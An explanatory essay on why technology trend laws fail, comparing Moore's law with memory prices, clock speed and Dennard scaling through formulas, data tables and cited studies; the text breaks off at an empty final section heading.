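# Why some technology trend laws fail: memory prices and other cases compared with Moore's Law

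## What a technology trend law claims

A technology trend law is a named claim that some measure of a technology improves by a steady percentage each year. The best known is Moore's law, which states that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Kryder's law covers hard disks, and Hwang's law covers flash memory. Transistor counts rose for decades. Computer memory prices fell for decades, but then the decline slowed, and prices rose in 2025 and 2026.

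Companies base their budgets on such trends, so a break in a trend can hurt them. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber give an example in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014). After floods in Thailand destroyed hard-disk factories in October 2011, disk prices rose, following some thirty years of decline. Computing firms that had promised cheap services based on the old trend struggled to deliver them.

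### The arithmetic of a steady rate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend laws on 53 technologies, from memory chips to beer. They write the law for a falling price as

p(t) = p(0)·e^(μt)

Here p(0) is the price at the start, p(t) is the price t years later, e is the constant of about 2.718, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the price falls. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives log p(t) = log p(0) + μt, the equation of a straight line with slope μ. People therefore draw these trends on logarithmic charts, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the step from $100 to $10 is as long as the step from $10 to $1. A price that starts at $100 and falls 30% a year loses $30 in the first year and only about $1.20 in the tenth, but on a logarithmic chart it drops by the same distance in both years,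 and the line bends if the decline slows.

A logarithm converts between the usual ways of stating a rate. If a price falls by a fraction r each year, then μ = ln(1 − r). The price halves in 0.693/|μ| years, its halving time, and falls tenfold in 2.303/|μ| years. For a fall of 30% a year, μ is ln 0.7, or −0.357, so the halving time is 0.693/0.357, or about 1.9 years.

| Fall per year | μ | Halving time | Time to a tenfold fall | What $100 becomes after ten years |
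|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.105 | 6.6 years | 21.9 years | $34.87 |
| 20% | −0.223 | 3.1 years | 10.3 years | $10.74 |
| 30% | −0.357 | 1.9 years | 6.5 years | $2.82 |
| 40% | −0.511 | 1.4 years | 4.5 years | $0.60 |
| 50% | −0.693 | 1.0 year | 3.3 years | $0.10 |

Small differences in the annual rate lead to large differences in price over time. If two products each cost $100 today, and one gets 10% cheaper every year while the other gets 30% cheaper, the first will cost about 12 times as much as the second in ten years. A buyer who planned for the faster decline but got the slower one would then need about 12 times the budget.

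Writers state the same trend sometimes as a price and sometimes as a quantity per dollar, and the percentages differ. If the price of a gigabyte falls 30% in a year, a dollar buys 43% more gigabytes, and if the price falls 50%, a dollar buys 100% more. "Improving by 40% a year" could therefore mean that the price falls 40%, or that a dollar buys 40% more, which is a price drop of only 29%.

### Counts, densities, speeds and costs

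A trend law may be about a count (transistors on a chip), a density (transistors or bits in a given area), a speed, or a cost. People easily shift between these, as Ilkka Tuomi showed in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) by tracing decades of speeches and articles. A claim about the number of components on a chip became a claim about the chip's processing power, then about the power of whole computers, then about the price of computing, often with the same doubling time of 18 months. Each step adds an assumption. For instance, a whole computer's power also depends on fetching data from outside the processor, over links that Tuomi puts at about ten times slower than those inside it.

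These quantities can grow at different rates because each depends on something the others do not. A chip's transistor count is its density multiplied by its area, so a maker can raise the count by building a bigger chip at the same density. Speed depends on how fast the transistors switch as well as how many there are. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, stopped improving exponentially in 2004, but transistor counts kept rising because makers began putting several processors on one chip.

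A law about cost also depends on manufacturing expenses. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. If a new manufacturing process doubles the density but makes each square millimetre 50% more expensive, the cost per transistor falls by a quarter rather than by half. If each square millimetre becomes twice as expensive, the cost per transistor does not fall at all, so a law about cost can fail even while a law about density still holds.

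Memory and storage add their own physics:

- DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the main working memory of computers. It stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor.
- HBM (high-bandwidth memory) consists of stacks of DRAM chips, which makers place beside the processor in AI chips.
- NAND flash is the memory in solid-state drives and phones, and it keeps its data without power.
- A hard disk records bits as magnetised patches on a spinning disk, which a moving head reads and writes.

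Making transistors smaller does not shrink the magnetised patches that store data on a hard disk. Farmer and Lafond therefore treat the exponential improvement of hard disks as an independent fact, even though computers need both transistors and hard disks, and demand for one increases demand for the other.

### Production cost and market price

The production cost of a gigabyte is what the maker spends to make it. The market price is what a buyer pays, which includes the maker's margin and moves with supply and demand. Suppose that over two years a maker cuts its production cost from $2.00 to $1.60 a gigabyte, while a shortage lifts the market price from $2.50 to $4.00. The customer pays 60% more even though better technology has cut the production cost by 20%.

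Chip prices have diverged from costs in both directions. Tuomi reports that Robert Noyce, then at Fairchild, promised in the early 1960s to sell chips well below what they cost to make, expecting the cost to fall soon. In 1983 the industry built factories as fast as it could to meet its customers' forecasts. Demand was about a third of those forecasts, and prices collapsed, though nobody had found a much cheaper way to make a chip. A price series can therefore be a poor guide to the technology over a few years, although cost and price tend to move together over decades, since makers cannot sell at a loss forever and high margins attract new factories.

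Many studies don't clearly separate cost from price, usually because they lack the data. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, p may be "either the unit cost or the unit price". Most of their series are costs and a few are prices, and they accept that mixing them adds noise. Which one a law should track depends on how it will be used. Production cost is better evidence of whether engineers are still making progress, but buyers need to forecast the market price.

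### Which dollars, and which product

Adjusting for inflation changes the measured rate at which a price falls. Farmer and Lafond give the price of solar modules as $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 310. In 2013 dollars, the 1956 price was about $1,910, so the price fell by a factor of about 2,330. The average annual fall is 9.6% without the adjustment and 12.7% with it. A difference of three percentage points matters little when a price is falling 40% a year but a great deal when the fall has slowed to 5%, so the adjustment is most important when a trend is failing.

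A price trend also depends on which products it includes. A series based on the cheapest gigabyte on sale can switch products from month to month, while an average depends on what people buy. Suppose half of all gigabytes sell at $2 and the other half, which are faster, sell at $4, so the average is $3. If buyers shift towards the faster memory until it makes up three quarters of the gigabytes sold, the average rises to $3.50 although neither price has changed.

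It can also be unclear which year to assign to a product. DRAM chips holding 16 kilobits were available in 1976, but Tuomi notes that they could just as well be dated to 1983, based on shipments. Choosing between such dates can make an irregular trend look straight, and Tuomi complains that most charts of Moore's law come with no explanation of how the chips were dated.

Changes in quality are even harder to account for. The median price of a desktop computer in the United States roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990, then fell back by 1999 to about its 1978 level, but these prices don't reflect improvements in the machines. Economists adjust for quality by estimating what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or processor speed, and calculating what last year's machine would cost today. Tuomi reports one such estimate, in which desktop and notebook prices fell about 25% a year from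 1979 to 1999. Estimates for the late 1990s vary by method, with some showing a rise in quality-adjusted prices and others a fall of more than 30% a year. Price per gigabyte is less affected by this problem because it tracks a fixed unit of capacity, though it still misses improvements in speed and durability.

### The claim that all information technology improves this way

The broadest trend law comes from the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) defines exponential growth much as the formula above does, as multiplication by a constant factor in each unit of time, and claims that computing has grown faster than that. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic chart because the doubling time had shortened.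 Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

His explanation allows individual trends to fail. Each method, such as shrinking transistors, improves quickly for a while and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, and a new method takes over. On that view, the general law would still hold after Moore's law ended if a successor arrived in time.

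Kurzweil's later wording was less careful. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology" is growing at an exponential pace. In a 2012 book, he narrowed the claim to capacity and price-performance (the computing speed a dollar buys) but called the trajectories "amazingly precise". He has not dropped the claim since. A Cato Institute review of his 2024 book describes a law by which information technologies get exponentially better and cheaper. In an interview about the same book on the radio programme Science Friday, he based his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 on a graph of price-performance. He described the graph as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, whereas the 2001 essay had reported a curve.

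Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote their 2014 reply for readers who had concluded from such books that every information technology improves exponentially all the time. They granted that Kurzweil could not have meant this literally, since he knew that clock speed had stalled. Their own data showed computations per dollar still on trend, but growth in capacity per dollar had slowed for DRAM and for SRAM, a faster memory that processors use for data they need immediately. Hard-disk prices had been comparatively flat since the floods.

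An earlier dispute between Tuomi and Kurzweil shows how people can disagree about whether the same history is exponential. Tuomi had argued that the popular versions of Moore's law did not fit the data. Kurzweil replied that, if this were true, two computers he had used could never have existed: a machine at MIT in 1967 that cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions a second, and a recent $2,000 machine that ran a billion. He also said Tuomi was trying to prove that progress was linear, which Tuomi had not claimed. Muehlhauser and Rieber, drawing on Tuomi's reply, conclude that Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it very loosely.

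Kurzweil's two computers show at least a four-million-fold improvement in speed per dollar, but two points give only an average rate. They would look the same whether progress was steady, came in bursts, or nearly stopped some years before the second purchase.

According to a price index that Tuomi cites, memory chip prices fell about 41% a year in the late 1970s, 37% in the early 1980s and 19% from 1986 to 1996. The halving time went from 16 months to more than three years. The whole period was exponential in the loose sense, since prices fell a long way and kept falling, but in the strict sense the law of the 1970s had failed by 1990. An average rate can also hide large differences between years. Farmer and Lafond put the mean μ for DRAM at −0.45 over 37 years of data, a fall of 36% a year, but the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.38. If they followed a bell curve, about one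 year in three fell outside a range that runs from a 7% drop to a 56% drop.

A forecaster needs the strict sense because it yields a number that can turn out wrong. But a constant exponential rate does not hold over a long enough period. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues examined six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of them reaching back to the nineteenth century, and could reject a constant rate in all six. They describe the long-run trends as faster than exponential, but Gordon Moore warned in a 2003 keynote, according to Intel's transcript, that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation over 50 years or less. Someone buying hardware only needs to know whether the past decade's rate will hold for the next decade, for the particular quantity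 they are paying for.

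## Moore's law and what it has and has not delivered

Gordon Moore first stated his law as a claim about cost. In 1965, when he ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, integrated circuits (chips that hold many electronic components on one piece of silicon) still went mostly into expensive machines such as missiles. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that they would become the cheap way to make electronics in general. He wrote that, at any given time, the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, to about 50 in 1965, and he expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975.

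The minimum exists because adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, since one bad component can ruin a chip. In a simplified model, a chip costs C to make and has N components, each of which works with probability q, and the chip works only if all of them do. The cost per component on a working chip is then C/(N·q^N), which is lowest at N = −1/ln q. This is about 50 components if 98% of components work, and about 1,000 if 99.9% do. In this model, makers can double the number of components at which this cost is lowest every year only by halving the component failure rate every year.

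Moore also predicted that the manufacturing cost per component would fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, a decline of 37% a year.

Moore based his forecast on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry. The first was a single transistor, and sixteen yearly doublings from there give 65,536 components in 1975. In an interview published as *Gordon E. Moore* (Gibbs, 1997), he later said that he had no feeling for how precise the forecast was, and that precision did not matter to his argument.

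### The 1975 revision and the 18-month version

Ten years later, in 1975, Moore, by then at Intel, checked the forecast. The most complex chip he counted was a memory with about 32,000 components, one doubling short of the target. He had changed the measure slightly, from the number of components that minimized the cost per component to the largest number on any chip on sale. He later explained that costs rise so steeply above the cheapest number that the most complex chip can't be far above it.

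Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, examined the sources of this growth. Yearly doubling since 1959 implied an increase of about 65,000-fold. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines with narrower gaps between them had raised density about 32-fold. Together these explain a factor of 640, which leaves about 100 for what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness". Much of that came from reducing the space used for wiring and for the gaps that isolate components from one another, which had taken up a lot of the surface of early chips. Mollick (2006) also includes computer-aided design in this factor.

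The 1975 memory was a charge-coupled device, in which the active parts sit side by side with almost nothing between them. Moore thought better packing could increase the number of components per chip by at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the time it took for that number to double would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

The slowdown began immediately. Moore explained in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that he had allowed for a five-year delay because he knew Intel was developing larger CCD memories. Those memories never reached the market because stray radiation from packaging materials corrupted the stored bits. He also found that he had been a little too cautious about the new rate. Larger chip area and finer lines had supplied about 9.3 of the 16 doublings up to 1975, or one every 1.7 years, and chips over the next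 two decades followed that rate more closely than the two-year rate he had predicted.

Moore never gave 18 months as the doubling time. According to Intel's transcript of his 2003 keynote, the figure came from his colleague Dave House, who was talking about processor performance. Transistors were becoming faster as well as more numerous, so House expected performance to double faster than transistor counts. His version depended on rising clock speeds, which stalled in 2004. The figure also has some basis in transistor counts. In an interview with Semiconductor Digest, *Moores Law extended*, Moore said that counts had doubled every 18 months for a while. DRAM capacity rose about fourfold every three years, which is the same rate.

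### How later levers replaced earlier ones

For decades, chipmakers continued to fit more components on a chip mainly by making features smaller. Each new generation of manufacturing process cut line widths to about 0.7 of their previous size, which roughly halved the area a component needed (0.7 squared is 0.49). Moore said in 2003 that new generations had historically come every three years but had recently begun to come every two.

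Shrinking a transistor eventually makes it hard to switch off. A transistor has a gate, an electrode that controls the current through a channel beneath it, with a thin insulator between them. By 2003 that insulator was a few molecular layers thick, and current leaked through it. Intel showed an experimental insulator made of a different material, which could be thicker for the same electrical effect and cut the leakage about a hundredfold. Makers then changed the transistor's shape to give the gate better control of the channel. In a FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers it on three sides. In the later gate-all-around design, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which improves control further.

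Adding more layers of wiring also required an invention. Each layer of a chip leaves an uneven surface, and Moore recalled that more than two or three layers of metal had been unmanageable. IBM's method of polishing every layer flat made seven layers possible by 2003.

By the 2010s, the names of process generations no longer matched any physical measurement. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* article notes that a label such as "3 nanometres" is unrelated to the physical size of the transistors.

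Making chips larger to fit more transistors ran into a hard limit. A lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern with light, can expose only about 800 square millimetres of silicon at a time, and Nvidia's GV100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2017, already measured 815. Flash-memory makers fitted more transistors into a product by stacking layers of cells, and processor makers began joining several dies, or separate pieces of silicon, in one package. A recent example is Nvidia's Rubin GPU, whose January launch was covered in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). According to Nvidia, it consists of two dies of the largest printable size, connected by a high-speed link.

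### Transistor counts up to 2026

The table lists Intel processors up to 2010 and Nvidia's largest data-centre GPUs from then on. Each doubling time covers the period since the chip in the row above. The density for Rubin is based on an area of about 800 square millimetres per die, as reported in HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026).

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² | Doubling time, count | Doubling time, density |
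|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 12 | 190 | | |
| Intel 80486 | 1989 | 1.18 million | 173 | 6,800 | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 217 | 194,000 | 2.1 years | 2.3 years |
| Intel Nehalem-EX | 2010 | 2.3 billion | 684 | 3.4 million | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Nvidia GF100 | 2010 | 3.2 billion | 526 | 6.1 million | new series | new series |
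| Nvidia GV100 | 2017 | 21.1 billion | 815 | 25.9 million | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |
| Nvidia GH100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 814 | 98 million | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | about 1,600, in two dies | about 210 million | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |

The 1975 forecast was remarkably accurate for transistors per chip. Intel's counts rose a millionfold in 39 years, doubling every 1.96 years. The Computer History Museum's *2015* entry, which takes an Nvidia chip with 8 billion transistors as its endpoint, gives growth of 41% a year from 1971 to 2015, also a doubling every two years.

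Growth then slowed. Intel's largest server processor went from 2.3 billion transistors in 2010 to 7.2 billion in 2016, a doubling time of 3.6 years. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, said the company was taking about two and a half years per generation, and Intel traced the slowdown to its 22-nanometre generation of around 2012. Transistor counts on Nvidia's chips doubled about every 2.6 years between 2010 and 2022.

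Rubin appears to restore the two-year pace only when its two dies are counted as one chip. Each die has about 168 billion transistors, 2.1 times as many as the single die of 2022, so the count per die has been doubling every 3.7 years. Joining two dies doubled the total again. Blackwell, the previous generation, had already joined two dies in 2024, with 208 billion transistors across both.

Density never grew as fast as the transistor count in these chips. It doubled about every 2.8 years from 1971 to 2010, and the rest of the growth in count came from larger chips. Nehalem-EX has 57 times the area of the 4004. From 2010 to 2026 density doubled about every 3.1 years, a modest slowdown. These figures are rough because density also depends on what a chip contains. Memory cells pack more tightly than logic, and a designer can leave space between transistors to make them faster or easier to cool.

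### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

For the first few decades, cost followed the 1965 forecast closely. Moore estimated in 2003 that the average price of a transistor had fallen from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar over about 35 years. The price therefore fell by about 36% a year, halving every 1.6 years, which is almost exactly the rate he had predicted for 1965 to 1970. His figure is a market price (the industry's revenue divided by the number of transistors sold), but over such a long period it is a fair guide to production cost too.

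The dispute is about whether transistors kept getting cheaper after the 28-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2011. Zvi Or-Bach, who ran MonolithIC 3D, a chip-technology start-up promoting an alternative to shrinking transistors, argued in 2014 that 28 nanometres would be the last generation to make them cheaper. The lithography machines of the time could not print finer patterns in one exposure, so chipmakers had to expose some layers two or more times, which added cost. Intel's head of manufacturing, William Holt, told investors around the same time that Intel's cost per transistor was still falling. He agreed that each square millimetre of chip was becoming more expensive, but said that Intel was increasing transistor density fast enough to compensate.

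The debate over whether Moore's law has ended resurfaced in September 2022, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared it dead while defending the prices of new graphics cards. Days later Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said it was still alive. Both had a commercial interest in their claims, so wafer prices are better evidence than either statement.

A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, and the standard one is 300 millimetres across, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated what TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, charged for one. Their figures were about $2,900 at 28 nanometres and about $17,000 at 5 nanometres. The trade paper DigiTimes put a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 in 2022. Dividing these prices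 by wafer area and by the density of actual chips gives a rough cost of silicon per billion transistors. (Nvidia's "4-nanometre" process is a variant of the 5-nanometre one, so the table uses the same price for both.)

| Chip | Year | Process | Transistors per mm² | Wafer price | Silicon cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GM200 | 2015 | 28 nm | 13.3 million | $2,900 | $3.08 |
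| Nvidia GH100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 98 million | $17,000 | $2.45 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | about 210 million | $20,000 | $1.35 |
| Apple A7 | 2013 | 28 nm | 9.8 million | $2,900 | $4.18 |
| Apple A14 | 2020 | 5 nm | 134 million | $17,000 | $1.79 |
| Apple A17 | 2023 | 3 nm | 183 million | $20,000 | $1.55 |

On these estimates, the cost per transistor kept falling after 28 nanometres, but far more slowly. The decline averages about 7% a year for Nvidia's chips and 9% for Apple's, compared with 36% in Moore's day. Halving the cost used to take a year and a half and now takes seven to nine years. In the Nvidia rows, the cost fell by only a fifth in total between 2015 and 2022, so someone could reasonably have concluded in 2022 that progress had stopped.

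Several things could change the result. The wafer prices are estimates, large customers negotiate discounts, and a process usually becomes cheaper as it ages. The calculation also assumes that every chip on a wafer works and leaves out the costs of design and packaging. Packaging matters more when a product joins several dies. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the decline somewhat faster.

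The newest generation looks worse. Press reports in 2024 and 2025 put TSMC's price for a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000, around 50% more than for a 3-nanometre wafer, while TSMC advertised a density gain of only about 15%. If both numbers are right, a transistor costs about 30% more at 2 nanometres than at 3, at least at first. That would be the opposite of what Moore's law, in its original sense as a claim about cost, predicts, and buyers would be paying for lower power use and higher speed instead.

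### What kept it going

Moore's law held partly because the industry used the forecast to plan. Moore told Gibbs that the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy in one respect, because companies knew they had to keep pace with it to remain competitive. He thought it had helped Japanese memory makers most. Once they saw DRAM chips going from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64 megabits, they knew what to build next, and they became formidable competitors.

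A shared target also helps suppliers coordinate. A new process generation needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings and design software from different companies at about the same time. No supplier wants to spend years on a machine that arrives before the rest is ready. The US Semiconductor Industry Association published roadmaps of expected line widths and their dates, and from 1998 an international roadmap did the same for the whole industry. Each company then tried to get slightly ahead of the published schedule, which may be why generations were arriving every two years around 2003 instead of every three, as the roadmap had projected.

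A roadmap can't make an impossible target achievable. In 1975 Moore also extrapolated the trend in wafer size, half in jest, and later recalled that it led to wafers 56 inches across. Today's standard is 12 inches. The final edition of the international semiconductor roadmap, in 2016, dropped Moore's law as its organising principle and focused instead on what particular applications would need.

Keeping up with Moore's law also became steadily more expensive. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, states that the cost of a chip factory rises exponentially. In 1995 Moore put the cost of a typical piece of production equipment at about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and he expected it to reach $12 million within a couple of years, a thousandfold rise, or about 26% a year. The new machines processed no more wafers per hour than the old ones, but the wafers had 16 times the area,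 so equipment cost per unit of silicon had risen about 60-fold. Finer lines alone had raised density several thousandfold. Transistors could keep getting cheaper despite Rock's law as long as density rose so much faster than the cost of processing silicon. Since the 28-nanometre generation, the two have grown at much closer rates.

In 1995 factories under construction cost more than $2 billion, and Moore expected money to limit progress before physics did. By 1997 he was less worried. Intel had factories costing $2.5 billion or more, but capital seemed plentiful, and sales had grown enough to pay for them. According to his 2003 figures, the industry's revenue had risen 80-fold in 35 years, because buyers responded to cheaper transistors by using vastly more of them. Revenue can't keep growing faster than the world economy indefinitely, because the industry would eventually make up the whole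 economy.

Research effort rose as well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, treats the doubling of transistor counts every two years as a constant growth rate of about 35% a year. It calculates an effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly skilled workers. That number was 18 times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Since the growth rate had not changed, each researcher contributed one eighteenth as much to it in 2014, a decline of about 7% a year.

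The exact factor depends on what counts as research on Moore's law. Chip companies also spend research money on designing products, which does little for density. But this can't easily explain such a large growth in effort, which also fits Moore's remark in 1997 that jobs his colleagues once did fairly casually now took teams of PhDs. Keeping density growing at a steady rate therefore took a steep rise in research effort. If the industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level and each researcher's contribution had still shrunk as it did, density growth would have slowed to about 2% a year by 2014.

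### Did the law survive by redefinition?

Sceptics object that Moore's law lasted because people kept changing it. Moore revised the doubling time from one year to two in 1975, and Krzanich cited that revision as a precedent when Intel slowed to two and a half. The measure changed too, from the number of components on a chip at minimum cost to the largest number on a chip, and then to the number in a package. Moore complained in 1995 that the term had come to cover almost anything in the industry that looked like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. With enough freedom to choose the doubling time and the measure, the law can hardly fail. For example, in 2020 the company Cerebras sold a processor that fills most of a wafer and has 2.6 trillion transistors. From the Intel 4004 to that processor, the transistor count doubled every 1.6 years, faster than Moore predicted in 1975.

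Moore's 1975 revision was a real forecast. He published it in advance, explained that the rate would change because one of the three sources of growth was running out, and gave a specific new rate that later chips could have contradicted. Transistor counts then followed it for about 35 years, through several changes of technology that he had not foreseen. If this revision counted as redefining the law, then any correction to a forecast would count as redefinition too.

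That defence doesn't cover the later changes. When Krzanich put the doubling time at two and a half years, he was describing a slowdown that had already happened, and makers began counting the transistors in whole packages after single dies had reached their maximum size. Supporters of the package count can cite Moore's 1965 article, in which he wrote that it might prove more economical to build large systems from smaller, interconnected parts. But Moore's test was cost, so a package of two dies continues the original trend only if it makes each transistor cheaper once the cost of joining the dies is included.

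## Processor clock speed and the limit set by heat

Clock speed rose alongside transistor counts for more than thirty years, then almost stopped rising around 2004 while the counts kept growing. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz (740,000 cycles a second) in 1971, and the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Speed therefore grew 30% a year, doubling every 2.7 years. Over the next twenty years, the top speed of desktop chips rose by only 63%.

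The speed of the first chip below comes from *CPU DB*, the Stanford VLSI Research Group's database of 790 processors. The second speed comes from Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015), and the next four come from TU Wien's *CPU clock speed*. Speeds after 2008 come from the makers' specifications.

| Year | Processor | Top clock speed | Change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
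| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 0.74 MHz | |
| 1979 | Motorola 68000 | 8 MHz | +35% |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 66 MHz | +16% |
| 2001 | Intel Pentium 4 | 2,000 MHz | +53% |
| 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3,800 MHz | +24% |
| 2008 | Intel Core 2 Duo | 3,333 MHz | −3% |
| 2018 | Intel Core i9-9900K | 5,000 MHz | +4% |
| 2024 | Intel Core i9-14900KS | 6,200 MHz | +4% |
| 2026 | AMD Ryzen 7 9850X3D | 5,600 MHz | −5% |

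The recent figures overstate the newer chips' sustained speed, because they are peak speeds that a processor reaches briefly, often while most of it is idle. The 2024 chip's base speed, which Intel specifies for sustained work, is 3.2 GHz, lower than the Pentium 4's in 2004.

Sources differ on when the trend ended. *CPU DB* dates the stall to about 2000, while others date it to 2004. TU Wien's figures suggest that growth slowed over several years. Clock speeds roughly doubled with each process generation from 500 to 180 nanometres, rose somewhat less at 130, and rose little from 90 onwards.

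### Faster transistors and shorter steps

Clock speed grew faster than transistor speed. *CPU DB* estimates that faster transistors alone would have brought processors to only about 500 MHz by the early 2010s.

The rest of the gain in clock speed came from doing less work in each cycle. A processor handles instructions in a pipeline, like an assembly line, and each clock pulse moves every instruction on by one stage. Splitting the work into more stages makes each stage shorter, so the clock can run faster. Intel's 80386, from 1985, had two stages, and the last major version of the Pentium 4 had more than thirty. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, attributed the doubling of clock speed in each generation equally to transistors that were 1.4 times faster and to a 1.4-fold reduction in logic steps per cycle.

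The second factor was bound to run out because each stage has to store its result for the next one, which takes about two or three gate delays (a gate delay is roughly the time one simple logic circuit takes to switch). That is at most a fifth of a cycle of 16 gate delays, but a quarter or more of a cycle of eight. Kahng put the practical minimum for a processor core at about 14 to 16 gate delays per cycle. A faster clock also helped less than it seemed to, because the time needed to fetch data from main memory had fallen only slowly.

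### Switching power and Dennard's rules

Faster transistors alone could still have raised the clock speed, had it not been for heat. Each time a circuit switches on and off, it charges a small capacitance C to the supply voltage V and then discharges it, which turns an energy of about CV² into heat. If it does so f times a second, its power is

P ≈ C·V²·f

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making chips hotter. Their paper appears as an appendix to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Under their rules, makers divide every dimension of the transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls by k. The smaller transistor also switches k times faster, so the clock can speed up by k. The new power per transistor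 is

(C/k)·(V/k)²·(k·f) = C·V²·f/k²

Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of the area, so power per square millimetre stays the same. Makers could therefore fit more transistors on a chip of a given size and run it at a faster clock speed without producing more heat.

If the voltage stays where it was, the power per transistor becomes

(C/k)·V²·(k·f) = C·V²·f

Each transistor uses as much power as before, but k² times as many now fit in each square millimetre, so power per area rises by a factor of k². In a typical process generation k is 1.4, so the heat from each square millimetre about doubles (1.4² = 1.96). After five such generations it would be 29 times as high.

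Holding the clock speed constant solves only part of the problem, because power per area still rises by a factor of k, or 40%, each generation if voltage is also fixed and the same share of the transistors keeps switching. Designers then have to leave more of the chip idle, lower the clock speed, or find circuits that switch less often.

Chipmakers never followed Dennard's rules exactly. According to *CPU DB*, processors stayed at 5 volts until the 600-nanometre generation, because other chips used that voltage and heat was not yet a concern. Voltage then fell, but only in proportion to roughly the square root of feature size. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, features became 16 times smaller, voltage fell about fourfold, and clock speed rose 200-fold. Power per area should have risen 200-fold by the formula (16 × 200/4²). It rose only about 32-fold because designers saved power in other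 ways, for example by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip.

The industry could accept that rise in power use for a long time because it started from a low level, with the 4004 using half a watt. By 2007 high-performance processors had levelled off at around 120 watts, since more powerful cooling and packaging would have cost too much.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without these rules, because the chips would have melted. This is plausible for the decades before 2005, but counts have kept growing for about twenty years since the rules stopped working. The rules were therefore necessary only for raising clock speed and the number of active transistors together.

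### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and it switches faster when the supply voltage is further above that threshold. Chipmakers therefore have to lower the threshold too if they want to lower the supply voltage without losing speed.

But a transistor still leaks some current when its gate voltage is below the threshold. At room temperature, the current through a conventional transistor falls at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts below the threshold. This figure depends on temperature, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier, and making the transistor smaller doesn't change it. Each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold therefore multiplies the leakage by about ten. The leakage continues even when the transistor is idle.

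Kahng's figures on how this would have worsened are from the 2001 edition of the chip industry's international roadmap (ITRS), whose design group he chaired. For high-performance processors, the roadmap projected that supply voltage would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, and the threshold from 0.19 volts to almost zero. By the 60-millivolt rule, that drop in the threshold would raise leakage about 1,300-fold; the roadmap projected 1,000-fold. In 2001, a transistor that was off passed about 1/90,000 of the current it passed when on. By 2016, it would have passed 1/150, on chips with billions of transistors.

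Chipmakers chose to stop lowering the voltage, and desktop processors still run at around one volt. The new insulators and transistor shapes described earlier reduced other kinds of leakage and brought real transistors closer to the 60-millivolt limit, but could not get past it. Switching power depends on the square of the voltage, so a chip uses about six times as much at 1 volt as it would at 0.4 volts.

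### The roadmap's failed forecast

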